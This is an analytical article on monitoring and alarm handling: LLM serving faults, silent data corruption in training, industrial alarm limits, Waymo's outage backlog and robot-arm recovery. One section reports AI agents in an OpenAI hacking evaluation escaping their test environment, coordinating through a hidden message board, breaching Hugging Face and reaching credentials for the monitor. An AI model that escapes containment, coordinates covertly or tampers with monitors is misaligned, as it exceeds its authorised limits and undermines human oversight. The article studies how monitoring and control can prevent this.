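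If they instead send 100 questions to each server, or 50,000 in all, a healthy server gives about 4 bad answers and a faulty one about 40. With the threshold at 15 bad answers, all four faulty servers will almost certainly raise an alarm, and the chance of even one false alarm among the other 496 is about 0.5%, if errors are independent. This test uses a similar total number of questions but also identifies the faulty servers.

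A user whose messages keep going to a faulty server is in effect testing that server. The chance of three bad answers out of five is about 1 in 1,700 on a healthy server but almost 1 in 3 on a faulty one. The user therefore has good reason to complain long before the fleet average changes noticeably.

The engineers also have to group the data by something related to the cause of a fault, or a monitor can miss the fault even when the data is detailed. Grouping results by chip type would help to reveal the corrupted output. To find the misrouting, the engineers would need to look at short requests separately for each type of server.

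### The changes Anthropic made, and the faults of 2026

After the 2025 faults, Anthropic developed evaluations that better distinguish a working system from a broken one, and added a check for unexpected characters to its release process. The check takes little compute and would probably have caught the Thai characters, but it runs only when Anthropic releases new software. Anthropic also promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the live service and to develop tools for investigating user feedback while protecting users' privacy.

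The next spring brought similar complaints. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes them to three changes in the products built around the model:

- On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code to reduce delays. This was a deliberate trade-off, which it reversed on 7 April after users objected.
- On 26 March, it released an update that was meant to clear old reasoning once from any session left idle for over an hour. A bug made the software clear it again on every later turn, so Claude seemed forgetful and repeated itself. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
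- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short, which made Claude's programming worse. It withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

As before, each change affected different users at different times, and the company's evaluations did not at first reproduce the problem. The clearing bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce inside the company. The instruction on length had passed several weeks of testing. During the investigation, the company ran a broader set of evaluations, and one of them showed a 3% drop.

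It is hard to tell from this whether the 2025 measures helped. Anthropic immediately confirmed that the servers running the model were unaffected. Better monitoring there may be the reason, though the company does not claim this. The new faults were in the product layer, which tests of the model alone would not exercise, and users were still the first to raise an effective alarm about them.

Anthropic responded by having more of its staff use the same version of Claude Code as the public, running a broad set of evaluations for every change to the standing instructions, and releasing risky changes gradually. Gradual release limits harm and also helps engineers diagnose problems, because they can compare users who have the change with users who don't.

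### How one faulty chip can spoil a training run

The chips in these cases were given faulty instructions or settings. In *silent data corruption*, the instructions are correct but the chip computes the wrong result and raises no error. One such chip can damage a training run that uses thousands, because of how the machines share their work.

Training clusters commonly keep copies of the same model on many workers, each with one or more GPUs. At every step, each worker takes a different batch of text and calculates a gradient, the direction and size of the change that would reduce the model's error on that batch. The workers average their gradients, and each applies the average to its copy. An error in one worker's gradient therefore enters every copy in the same step, and the next saved checkpoint includes it.

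Averaging over many workers dilutes a small error but may not dilute a large one enough. Chips often store gradients in a 16-bit format with separate bits for a number's scale. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much one wrong scale bit changes a number. Flipping a particular bit from 0 to 1 multiplies a gradient value of one millionth by 65,536. If one of 1,000 workers has this error and the other 999 have the correct value, the average is still about 66 times too large.

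### How often it happens

The older figures come from Google and Meta. Google estimated that silent data corruption affected the training of its Gemini models every week or two. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta counted six unplanned interruptions from silent corruption in 54 days of training Llama 3. These were about 1.4% of all unexpected interruptions, according to *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026). Ordinary hardware failures were far more frequent. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) cites Meta's figure of one hardware failure every 2.78 hours on 16,000 GPUs.

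Meta's six cases include only those that stopped the job. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) checked the computation itself during 35 million GPU-hours of training at ByteDance, TikTok's owner. They found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs, only three of which had caused a visible failure. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would have about one incident every eight days, and five in six would go unnoticed without such checks.

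*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by another ByteDance team, describes 23 defective GPUs. Only a quarter of them showed the fault in tests before deployment, while 40% first showed it after about a year of use. Temperature, clock speed and the chips' own error counters all looked normal. Some chips failed every time they repeated the computation that had exposed the fault, while others failed as rarely as once in 100 million repetitions.

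Because these errors are rare, their cause is hard to identify. In one case, engineers restarted training ten times from the same checkpoint. The loss, which measures the model's error on its training text, rose sharply in the first two runs but not in the next two, then rose sharply again in several later runs, at different steps. A software bug would normally recur at the same point, so the team began to suspect the hardware. Zheng and colleagues report that engineers often spend days or weeks looking for a bug before they suspect the hardware.

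### What the corruption does to the model

Ma and colleagues compared healthy machines with 15 that a cloud provider had rejected for silent corruption. They trained the same model on each machine with every operation in a fixed order, so that any difference had to come from the hardware. During training from scratch, the loss was nearly identical on faulty and healthy machines, but the weights on the faulty machines drifted steadily away from the correct ones. The error at any one step was small, at most 5.1% of the size of the true gradient.

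Different weights do not always make a model worse. When the team fine-tuned an existing model to answer questions, most of the faulty machines produced models about as accurate as those from healthy machines. Their answers differed from the healthy model's no more than if the training data had come in another order. But on one machine the loss jumped near the end of a run, and the finished model scored zero on the question-answering test. On other machines similar jumps happened earlier, and the models had time to recover. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics*, which also used real faulty hardware, found that the damage depends strongly on how stable the training is.

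The size of the immediate jump in loss after an error is a poor guide to lasting damage. Xia and colleagues injected errors into different parts of two small models. Errors in the calculation of queries and keys, which determine how much attention the model pays to each earlier word, barely changed the loss at the time but left the largest difference at the end of training. Errors in several other parts caused large jumps that later faded. An alarm on sudden changes in the loss would therefore tend to miss the query and key errors while catching those whose effects fade.

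### Four ways to detect it

Monitoring the loss and the gradient size takes almost no extra computation, since training software calculates both anyway. When Zheng and colleagues injected faults, the loss revealed only 16% of them and the gradient size 17%, after more than 100 steps on average. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd and Wiesner, 2026) describes a method that checks for harmful changes to the model's weights and repeats the latest step when it finds one. In Xia and colleagues' comparison, a version of this method stopped heavy corruption from ruining the training, but it removed only about 40% of the lasting damage from light corruption.

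**Testing idle machines** means taking them out of service and running computations with known answers. Lei and colleagues report that this can take more than eight hours to identify one faulty GPU. It also misses faults that occur only with particular numbers or operations. The manufacturer's tests identified only two of eight machines known to be faulty. An earlier ByteDance figure for the detection rate was about 70%, and Lei and colleagues suggest that theirs is lower because all eight machines had already passed similar tests before entering the cluster. Repeating the tests doesn't solve the problem. On one faulty GPU, only one of 50 runs of the same small training job went wrong.

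**Checksums** use a shortcut to check the multiplication of matrices (tables of numbers), which makes up most of the work in training. Suppose the chip multiplies

A = [1 2; 3 4] and B = [5 6; 7 8]

where a semicolon starts a new row. The correct product is C = [19 22; 43 50].

1. Add up each row of C: 19 + 22 = 41 and 43 + 50 = 93.
2. Add up each row of B: 5 + 6 = 11 and 7 + 8 = 15.
3. Multiply A by those two sums: 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93.
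4. Compare the results of steps 1 and 3. If the chip had returned 54 instead of 50, step 1 would give 97 for the second row and step 3 would still give 93.

For large matrices, the check needs far less arithmetic than the multiplication, and it shows which row contains the error. It can miss two errors in the same row if they cancel out, but rounding is a bigger problem. Training uses low-precision numbers, so the two sums differ slightly even on a healthy chip, and small errors are hard to tell from rounding. Ma and colleagues found checksums unreliable for this reason.

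Lei and colleagues made these checks usable by adding up the results inside the chip, before it rounds them to 16 bits. When the sums were taken after rounding, an error had to be about 10,000 times larger to be detected as reliably. Their threshold doubles after an alarm and falls again when alarms stop. This keeps the number of alarms manageable, but a fault that caused errors steadily could raise the threshold for its own detection.

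**Repeating a computation** and comparing the two results bit by bit avoids the rounding problem, as long as the software performs every operation in the same order both times. Repeating everything would double the amount of computation, but many training programs already calculate some intermediate results twice, because they discard them to save memory and later need them again. Lei and colleagues store a short fingerprint of the first result and compare it with the second. These comparisons caught 12 of their 18 incidents. They would miss an error that a chip made identically both times, which only a second chip can expose.

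SDCHunter, built by Zheng and colleagues, finds faulty chips by comparing their results with those of other chips. After a suspicious event, it divides the cluster into two halves, gives both the same data from the last checkpoint and compares fingerprints of the results as they pass between groups of machines. If the halves disagree and it isn't clear which one is wrong, a third run on spare machines settles it. Within an hour, training can continue without the suspect group, and a detailed replay then finds the faulty GPU.

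| Method | Cost | Delay | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss and gradient size | Almost none | Over 100 steps on average, when it works | Damage that leaves the loss looking normal |
| Tests on idle machines | Hours out of service | Until the next test | Faults that need particular inputs |
| Checksums and fingerprints of repeated work | 1% to 2.6% of training time, or 0.86% when checksums cover only a sample | About one step | Operations without a check, and identical errors in both results |
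| Replay on two halves of the cluster | Under 4% of training time, plus up to an hour's interruption | Starts only after a visible anomaly | Corruption that causes no visible anomaly |

SDCHunter detected 91% of injected faults and all of the confirmed faulty GPUs from production. The second figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the confirmed GPUs appear to be mainly those that SDCHunter itself had found. Its first stage replays fewer than 100 steps, which seems unlikely to expose a fault that appears once in 100 million repetitions. Since most of Lei and colleagues' incidents caused no visible failure, replay alone would probably miss many of them or find them only after the damage had built up.

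Measuring more closely can also make a fault show up less often. When Zheng and colleagues added detailed checks to two faulty GPUs, the error rates fell, perhaps because the checks changed the timing of the work. Ma and colleagues also found that one of their machines made fewer errors when they paused it more often to compare results.

### Comparing each worker with the others

In a cluster, many workers run the same model at the same time, so each can be checked against the others, which isn't possible on a single machine. Xia and colleagues measure how much the size of the signal changes as it passes through certain layers, and compare each worker with the median of the others. One wrong value barely changes a median, but it could shift an average enough to go undetected.

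The team set the threshold at a multiple of the largest deviation seen in healthy training, then tested several multiples on 200 healthy steps and 96 injected faults. The results below are for Llama 3.2-1B, a small language model. Small faults corrupted 10 numbers each, and large faults corrupted 100,000.

| Multiple | False alarms (of 200 steps) | Small faults detected (of 48) | Large faults detected (of 48) |
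|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 33 | 48 | 48 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 17 | 41 |
| 2.0 | 1 | 17 | 41 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 17 | 41 |

Xia and colleagues chose a multiple of 2.5 for the alarm threshold. A false alarm only makes the cluster repeat a step, but at a multiple of 1.0 the cluster would repeat one healthy step in six. At 2.5, false alarms are rarer, but the monitor misses about two thirds of the small faults. The system also runs the query and key calculation twice and rescales the gradients so that a flipped bit is more likely to shrink a number than to enlarge it. With all three protections, training on the small models ended close to where it would have without faults.

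Seeing no false alarms in 200 steps is weak evidence that they will be rare in a run of many thousands, since a detector with a true false-alarm rate of 1% per step would still raise none about one time in eight. The team therefore tested the chosen threshold on another 1,628 healthy steps across two models and got one false alarm, or 0.06% per step. The tests used six GPUs and artificial faults, so the rates may differ on a large cluster with defective chips.

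Lei and colleagues make a similar comparison in production. Their system warns when one worker's checksum discrepancy is far above the 90th percentile across workers. It issued 21 warnings, and the paper accounts for 20 of them. Eleven came from GPUs that proved faulty, and three came from different GPUs early in training, when unusual values are normal. The other six came from a single GPU over a month. That GPU passed every diagnostic test, so engineers had to judge whether to keep using it.

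## Alarms that people had to judge at OpenAI in 2026 and Waymo in 2025

Many monitors rely on people to judge their alarms, as ByteDance's did for its last six warnings. This can fail even when the alarms are correct. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI staff received a few alarms about agents (models that carry out tasks on their own with software tools) but let the tests continue. In December 2025, cars run by the robotaxi company Waymo sent confirmation requests faster than staff could answer them.

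### Three alerts in 22 days

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report gives the dates of the alerts and the company's responses. Times are in UTC.

| Date | Signal or event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI reports none |
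| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags unusual network activity | Responders trace it to an evaluation; on-call staff advise that stopping is not required |
| 5 July, 19:50 | Alert after an outage of an internal service | Responders open an incident, take the service offline and rebuild it |
| 7 July | | Hacking evaluations resume |
| 11 to 13 July | Intrusion at Hugging Face | |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly reports a break-in | OpenAI contacts it the next day, as a customer |
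| 19 July, 12:03 | The monitoring tool flags unusual use of internal accounts | Responders begin stopping the runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the break-in | OpenAI blocks all new runs of the evaluation |

The alert of 27 June came 14 days before the intrusion began and 22 days before OpenAI started to stop the runs. The alert of 5 July came a little over five days before the intrusion, so either alert would have left ample time to respond.

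The alert that led to containment came eight days and seven hours after the first confirmed exposure of Hugging Face's data, at 04:38 on 11 July. This was the detection delay for the intrusion. The agents gained access to 956 stored secrets 2 hours and 40 minutes after the alert, and responders began stopping the runs 5 hours and 34 minutes after it. The secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors, which might have let the agents interfere with the monitor.

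OpenAI gives two slightly different accounts of what happened on 5 July. In one, a monitoring alert led to the investigation. In the other, responders noticed the unusual activity while recovering from the outage, which would mean people raised the alarm about the agents.

### Why correct alarms did not lead to a stop

The evaluation measures whether a model can find and exploit security weaknesses, so it normally produces activity that looks like an attack. Tracing the 27 June alert to the evaluation gave responders an explanation for the activity, but did not establish whether the agents had permission for it. The responders had found that the agents were using an internal software package service to leave one another messages and to reach other parts of the network. A structured signal could have shown this alongside the limits of the test, for example by reporting that agents in separate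 runs were communicating when they should have been working alone.

OpenAI responded much more strongly on 5 July. It revoked the agents' credentials, closed the weaknesses it had found and reported a flaw to the software's maker. This repaired the service but did not address the agents' tendency to look for ways around their limits. OpenAI resumed the evaluations on 7 July, and just after midnight on 8 July agents were on the internet again.

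OpenAI says the leaders of the July response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. But an internal team had seen an agent use it in late May, and the on-call responders had found it on 27 June. OpenAI has not fully explained why the leaders didn't know, and says it is still reviewing how its teams worked. It says such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety and security incidents, and that recognising it can take expertise from several teams. A research team might see an agent cheating on a task, a security team might see odd traffic from a hacking test, and a team repairing an outage might see a compromised service. Each observation has a fairly ordinary explanation on its own.

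To see how much the separation could matter, suppose there is a 1% chance beforehand that agents are escaping their limits, and each of the three observations is five times as likely if they are. One observation raises the chance to about 5%, and all three raise it to about 56% if they are independent. These observations probably weren't fully independent, because they all involved the same service, but someone who knew of all three would still have had much more reason to stop the runs than someone who knew of only one.

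Failing to combine the evidence is only part of the explanation. Even if the chance of an escape is only 5%, pausing is the better choice if an escape would do more than about 20 times as much harm as a pause. So the on-call staff on 27 June might have had reason to stop the run even without hearing from anyone else.

### An account written with hindsight

Most of what outsiders know about these decisions comes from OpenAI, which wrote its account after learning how events ended. OpenAI does not say how many other alerts its staff handled in those weeks or how many of them were harmless. The 27 June alert may have stood out much less at the time than it does in a table of warnings. The staff may also have been overloaded with other alarms.

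OpenAI writes in its technical report that some early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response, but in a blog post from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it writes that they "should" have. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, criticises the technical report for omitting the employees' reasoning. Without it, nobody outside the company can tell whether the on-call staff misjudged the danger, lacked information or thought they had no authority to stop the run.

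There may also have been pressure to continue. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quotes a New York Times report that two employees had told executives that new models were not being properly monitored during testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time. If this is accurate, better alerts alone might not have changed the outcome.

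### What OpenAI's other monitors would have caught

OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working, but they did not run on the evaluations in this incident. The company says the current version of these monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the intrusion at Hugging Face.

It makes similar claims about two safeguards from its public products. One is another model that reviews an agent's risky actions before the agent carries them out. In preliminary tests on recordings from the incident, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. The other is a set of classifiers that detect hacking, which would have flagged the evaluation's outputs as unsafe. The classifier result is weak evidence because hacking was the task. The classifiers would presumably also have flagged agents that stayed within the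 test, so they would not have helped responders pick out the ones that had left it.

OpenAI gives no false-alarm rates for any of these monitors. It also used lessons from the incident to improve its chain-of-thought monitor's detection of such behaviour. Validating an alarm threshold requires new data, so if the deployed version includes those improvements, replaying the same incident cannot validate its threshold.

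OpenAI published a later replay in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Diario TI, a technology news site, notes that no independent party has published a validation of this result.

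The 30 hours are also hard to reconcile with the technical report, which puts the agents' return to the internet about 76 hours before the first exposure of Hugging Face's data. The replay may count from a more serious escape on 9 July. If so, the result doesn't show whether the monitors would have raised an alarm about the earlier escape.

A real case from September is better evidence. A model in a training run reached the live internet. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused this type of training for its most advanced models while it strengthened their containment.

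The new system checks most alarms automatically before involving people. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes a first layer of simple classifiers that read the model's internal activity and are designed to miss fewer real problems, even if that means more false alarms. A second model reviews what they flag, and an investigating agent examines the remaining cases in more detail. This spares staff most of the false alarms, but a reviewer at any layer can also dismiss a true one.

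To catch failures that the first layer misses, OpenAI also sends the second layer a random 5% of the activity that the classifiers did not flag. This can reveal a common type of miss, but a single dangerous run that the classifiers overlooked has only a 1 in 20 chance of being in the sample. The most sensitive training runs go straight to the second layer.

### How a backlog formed at Waymo

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but occasionally ask staff to confirm their choice. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo says that its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also acknowledges that a sudden spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, and that the delayed answers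 added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of cars standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo has not published how many requests there were, how many staff were answering them or how long the cars waited. The 7,000 figure counts successful crossings, so it does not show how often the process failed.

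Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution during its early deployment, and they had worked during smaller outages. Cars normally request help for unrelated reasons, so their requests are spread out. The power cut made many cars request help at the same time for the same reason, and the fleet had grown since Waymo designed the process.

The stalled cars also blocked one another. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that staff may have to free one robotaxi before another can move, which is difficult if they handle each car separately. Answering requests in the order they arrive could be a poor strategy, because the car at the front of a blocked lane may be far down the list.

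As the outage continued and officials urged people to stay off the streets, Waymo paused its service. It told the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. Afterwards, it began giving the whole fleet information about regional power cuts so that cars could cross dark intersections "more decisively". It also promised to improve its emergency plans and its training for the emergency services.

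The information about power cuts lets a car recognise a dark traffic signal as part of a known outage. This should reduce the number of requests to staff, just as a higher threshold reduces the number of alarms, but it also means that staff no longer check some crossings. Whether that matters depends on how often staff used to correct the cars, which Waymo does not report. If they overruled the car in 1% of cases, eliminating 1,000 requests would let through about 10 decisions that a person would have changed.

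### When requests arrive faster than answers

Suppose five people answer requests for a hypothetical fleet and each answer takes one minute. Together they can handle 5 requests a minute. Normally 2 arrive per minute, so cars rarely wait long. During a power cut, the number rises to 8. After *t* minutes:

backlog = (8 − 5) × *t* = 3*t* requests

waiting time for a new request = 3*t* / 5 minutes

After 20 minutes, 60 cars are waiting, and a car that joins the queue then will wait 12 minutes before anyone looks at its request. If a car can wait only one minute before it holds up traffic, the staff begin to miss that deadline after 100 seconds. When the lights come back on and requests fall to 2 a minute, the staff need another 20 minutes to clear the backlog.

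Confirmation time therefore depends on how many other alarms are waiting. An engineer who measured one minute on an ordinary day and budgeted for that would badly underestimate the wait during the power cut. Three more people would stop the backlog from growing but would not shrink it. Halving the requests to 4 a minute or answering each one in 30 seconds would prevent a lasting backlog.

Real queues are less regular. A stuck car will not send a new request from the next intersection, which slows the queue's growth. But it can block other cars and make them request help too.

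### Alarm overload, alarm fatigue and the limits used in industry

*Alarm overload* occurs when alarms arrive faster than people can deal with them, as at Waymo. *Alarm fatigue* is a gradual loss of attention or trust after many alarms prove false or unimportant. It can develop even if people have plenty of time for each alarm. Since most alarms about rare failures are false, someone who checks them all day has good reason to expect the next one to be false.

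Chemical plants and refineries have dealt with both problems for decades. Their main guidance is in the American standard ISA-18.2, the international standard IEC 62682, and EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of equipment users. EEMUA 191 first appeared in 1999, and its current edition is EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024). All three documents put the highest long-term average that one operator can manage at 12 new alarms an hour, according to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering. Emerson, which makes control systems for such plants, gives these typical values:

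| Measure for one operator | Target | Level that calls for action |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per hour | Under 12 | Over 18 |
| Share of 10-minute periods with more than 10 alarms | Under 1% | Over 5% |
| Share of alarms with high priority | About 5% | Over 15% |

The averages can hide short bursts, so the guidance also covers *alarm floods*. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) gives the example of a flood that starts at more than ten alarms in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. Chemical Engineering notes that an operator may keep up with ten alarms in ten minutes for a short time, but only if they are simple. ABB, another maker of control systems, warns that in extreme cases operators may more or less ignore the whole alarm system.

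These limits come largely from companies' practical experience in running plants, and they do not transfer directly to other work, where a sensible limit has to be based on how long each alarm takes. In the queue example, each person gets 24 requests an hour on an ordinary day. That is twice the limit, but it keeps them busy only 40% of the time because each request is one short question. During the power cut, each person gets 16 requests in ten minutes, which is a flood by the industrial definition and also more than they can answer. Someone who needs 30 minutes to investigate each alert can handle only two an hour.

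*State-based alarming*, an idea from industry, means changing the alarms according to what the plant is doing. It is more relevant to the three alerts OpenAI describes than limiting the number of alarms, which would not have helped because the alerts came over 22 days. exida, a safety consultancy, reports that the US Chemical Safety Board listed the lack of state-based alarming among the factors behind a gas-well blowout that killed five workers in Oklahoma in 2018. Waymo's use of information about power cuts is similar, since a dark traffic signal is less surprising during an outage. In a hacking evaluation, a state-based monitor could ignore attacks on the assigned target but still raise an alarm about any activity beyond it.

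### Owner, deadline, authority and default

People can confirm alarms reliably only after the organisation has decided who is responsible for each alarm, how soon that person must decide, whether they can stop the system, and what happens if nobody answers. The table compares the two cases on these points.

| Requirement | OpenAI on 27 June | OpenAI's rules after the incident | Waymo on 20 December |
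|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | On-call staff, but their finding did not reach the leaders of the next response | Specific teams for each misalignment incident (planned) | Staff who answered requests from cars |
| Deadline | None reported | 30 minutes after a severe alert reaches responders | None published |
| Authority to stop | Not clear from OpenAI's account | Responders can end the experiment | The company could pause the whole service |
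| Default | The run continued | Pause if doubt remains; automatic stop if nobody answers (planned) | Some cars waited in traffic |

Whoever is responsible for an alert also needs access to earlier observations. If OpenAI had kept one record for the internal service, the person who handled the 5 July incident could have seen the observation from May and the alert from June. OpenAI says it will specify which teams must take part in responses to such behaviour, but this will help only if those teams also share what they have already found.

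Under its 30-minute deadline, OpenAI expects responders to pause an activity unless they can establish that the alert is a false positive. They no longer need to show that the activity is dangerous before they stop it.

The total delay can be longer than 30 minutes. OpenAI is moving towards checking its most sensitive runs at least every 30 minutes, and it aims to notify staff within another 30 minutes of finding concerning activity. If each step takes the full time, the agents could continue for 90 minutes. On 19 July, the agents reached the stored secrets 160 minutes after the alert, so a 90-minute process might have stopped them in time. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that much of the activity at Hugging Face took place within 13 hours. Stopping faster agents would require a shorter deadline, and OpenAI eventually aims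 to shut down severe cases without waiting for a person.

The rule might still have failed on 27 June. The alert was genuine, but responders who had traced it to an evaluation could easily have classified it as harmless and let the run continue. A better remedy for that mistake is OpenAI's plan to list behaviours that require escalation, including attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents. Responders would then have to escalate what they had found even if they knew which test it came from.

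The right default depends on how much harm waiting would do. Pausing an evaluation wastes computing time and delays research, but letting it continue may allow irreversible harm, so stopping is usually safer. Staying put would have suited the Cruise car after its collision, but it is a worse default for a car at a dark traffic light, where waiting blocks the road and can cause harm. If nobody answers within a set time, the car at the light could pull over before the intersection or, if it has a clear view, take its turn as at any four-way stop.

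Waymo could also set a default for the whole fleet. When the expected wait passes the deadline, the system could stop sending cars into the affected area without waiting for staff to notice the backlog. This would keep new cars out of the queue while staff dealt with those already in it.

However, stopping by default makes false alarms more disruptive. If severe alerts are frequent and usually false, responders will have a reason to dismiss them quickly to avoid another pause. The rule will then encourage alarm fatigue, even though it works only if responders take alerts seriously. OpenAI would need to track how many alerts its responders dismiss and have someone else re-examine a sample of those.

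Someone should also be responsible for approving a restart, based on a set standard of evidence. OpenAI resumed its evaluations less than two days after opening the 5 July incident, when it had repaired the service but did not understand what the agents were doing with it. It now plans to specify who can approve a restart. That person should ask whether the repair would stop the agents from finding another way out, which can't be determined by testing only the repaired weakness.

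## Robot arms and the cost of acting on an alarm

Under OpenAI's new rules, responders should pause when in doubt. But when a robot arm is doing routine work, a needless stop can be worse than the failure it was meant to cut short. Someone has to put the objects back and the arm has to start again, while a real failure might have led only to another minute of fumbling.

In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off in simulation. Their robots run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. To build one, developers usually start with a model trained on images and text, then train it further on recordings of robots doing tasks.

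### Replaying a run from saved moments

The team ran two of these models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, on simulated tasks from a benchmark called LIBERO. Most of the analysis uses LIBERO-Plus, a harder version that changes conditions such as the camera position, the lighting or the layout of the objects. A run fails if the arm has not finished the task after 220 steps. Of the 1,562 runs, 262 failed.

The software saved the complete state of the simulator and the model every 8 or 10 steps. The team could then go back to a saved moment and let the simulation run on from there with different responses. They did this 128,340 times, and compared three responses:

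- **Continuing.** The model carries on as before.
- **Scripted recovery.** The arm freezes, puts down whatever it was gripping, backs away and lets the model try again. The script uses up 20 or 30 of the remaining steps.
- **Stopping and starting again.** The run ends, the scene goes back to its starting state and the arm makes a new attempt. The team calculated the cost of this response instead of simulating it.

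Each replay added small random disturbances to the arm's movements, because without them continuing would often reproduce the original failure. In 61 failed runs that the team could replay exactly without disturbances, continuing never succeeded. So slightly different movements would probably have saved a failed run that was "recoverable by continuing".

### The recoverability horizon

The *recoverability horizon* is the last saved moment at which at least one available response still has a good enough chance of completing the task in the remaining steps. The team found it by experiment, setting the threshold at 50% and estimating the chance cautiously, so a response had to succeed in about 10 of 16 replays to pass. The horizon is much like the response deadline, but it concerns completing a task instead of preventing harm.

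Whether a failing run can be recovered depends on the responses available as well as on the robot's state. In one of the team's examples, the arm drops a block almost out of reach. If the model continues, it fails repeatedly until time runs out, but the robot can complete the task by starting again. The time allowed also matters. When the team gave π0.5 a fresh time limit from each saved moment, the verdict on whether a failed run was recoverable changed for 29 of 55 runs.

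| Robot | Failed runs | Recoverable by continuing | Recoverable by the script |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Plus | 66 | 14 | 33 |
| π0.5 on LIBERO-Plus | 55 | 25 | 25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, weakened with noise | 51 | 50 | 43 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, weakened with more noise | 87 | 51 | 41 |

In the top row, 34 of the 66 failures were recoverable with at least one of the two responses, and the other 32 were not recoverable with either. In the 13 runs that had a horizon under both responses, the script moved the horizon later by a median of 40 steps. An alarm is most useful between the two horizons, because the arm may well succeed without help before then, and the script no longer works afterward.

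The script made the weakened robots perform worse. A likely reason is that they failed mostly through random errors that another try could fix, while the script used up steps and made the arm let go of objects it was holding properly.

A robot arm often passes the point of no return before anything looks wrong. In the LIBERO-Plus runs where OpenVLA-OFT dropped an object, the horizon for continuing came a median of 34 steps before the drop. The monitors usually raised their alarms after this horizon, but that alone doesn't show that they were slow. In the OpenVLA-OFT tests, an alarm at a random moment would also have been too late in about 73% of the recoverable failures.

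An alarm raised before the horizon doesn't guarantee a rescue either. The team replayed 20 failed runs more thoroughly, and in 8 of them the script's chance of success fell and later rose again.

### The break-even false-alarm rate

Even if restarting would work, it may not be worth it. That depends on how stopping and restarting the robot at every alarm compares with never intervening, in which case a failing run continues to the time limit and then needs a reset.

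Catching a failure saves only the steps between the alarm and the time limit, because the run would have needed a reset either way. A false alarm costs a reset that nobody needed, plus the expected cost of completing the task from a fresh start, minus the steps that the interrupted run would still have taken. The two balance when

*pd* × *c*(*T* − *t*) = (1 − *p*)*f* × (1 + *C* − *c*(*S* − *s*))

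Solving for *f* gives the break-even false-alarm rate:

*f* = *pdc*(*T* − *t*) / ((1 − *p*)(1 + *C* − *c*(*S* − *s*)))

Costs are measured in resets, so the 1 is the cost of one reset. The values below are for OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Plus, with a simple monitor that raises an alarm when the gripper has hardly moved for a while.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Share of runs that fail | 13.7% |
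| *d* | Detection rate | 87.9% |
| *c* | Cost of one step | 0.00103 |
| *T* | Length of a failing run | 220 steps |
| *t* | Average time of the alarm in a failing run | Step 133 |
| *S* | Steps a wrongly stopped run would have taken | 116 |
| *s* | Average time of a false alarm | Step 62 |
| *C* | Expected cost of completing a task with no interventions | 0.297 |

The cost of a step comes from an assumption that a typical successful run, which takes 97 steps, costs a tenth as much as a reset. The calculation for 1,000 attempts is then:

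1. A caught failure saves 87 steps, worth 0.09 resets.
2. A false alarm costs 1 + 0.297 − 0.056 = 1.24 resets.
3. About 137 attempts fail and the monitor catches 121 of them, which saves 10.8 resets in total.
4. This pays for 8.7 false alarms, or 1.0% of the 863 healthy runs.

The team set the monitor's threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate, but on new runs the rate was 7.25%, or about 63 false alarms. These caused 78 resets, while catching real failures saved 10.8. One false alarm cancels out the savings from 14 caught failures. Overall, the monitor added about 0.08 resets per completed task.

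A better detector would not solve this by itself. Even an ideal detector that recognised every failing run at its first step would need a false-alarm rate of no more than 2.8% to 3.3% on this robot, depending on when the false alarms came, and 2.0% to 2.4% on π0.5. At these limits, a 5% target is too high for any monitor that responds by starting again.

### When failures are common or restarts are cheap

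The next table uses the same formula to recalculate *C* under other conditions, with the monitor's detection rate and alarm times unchanged.

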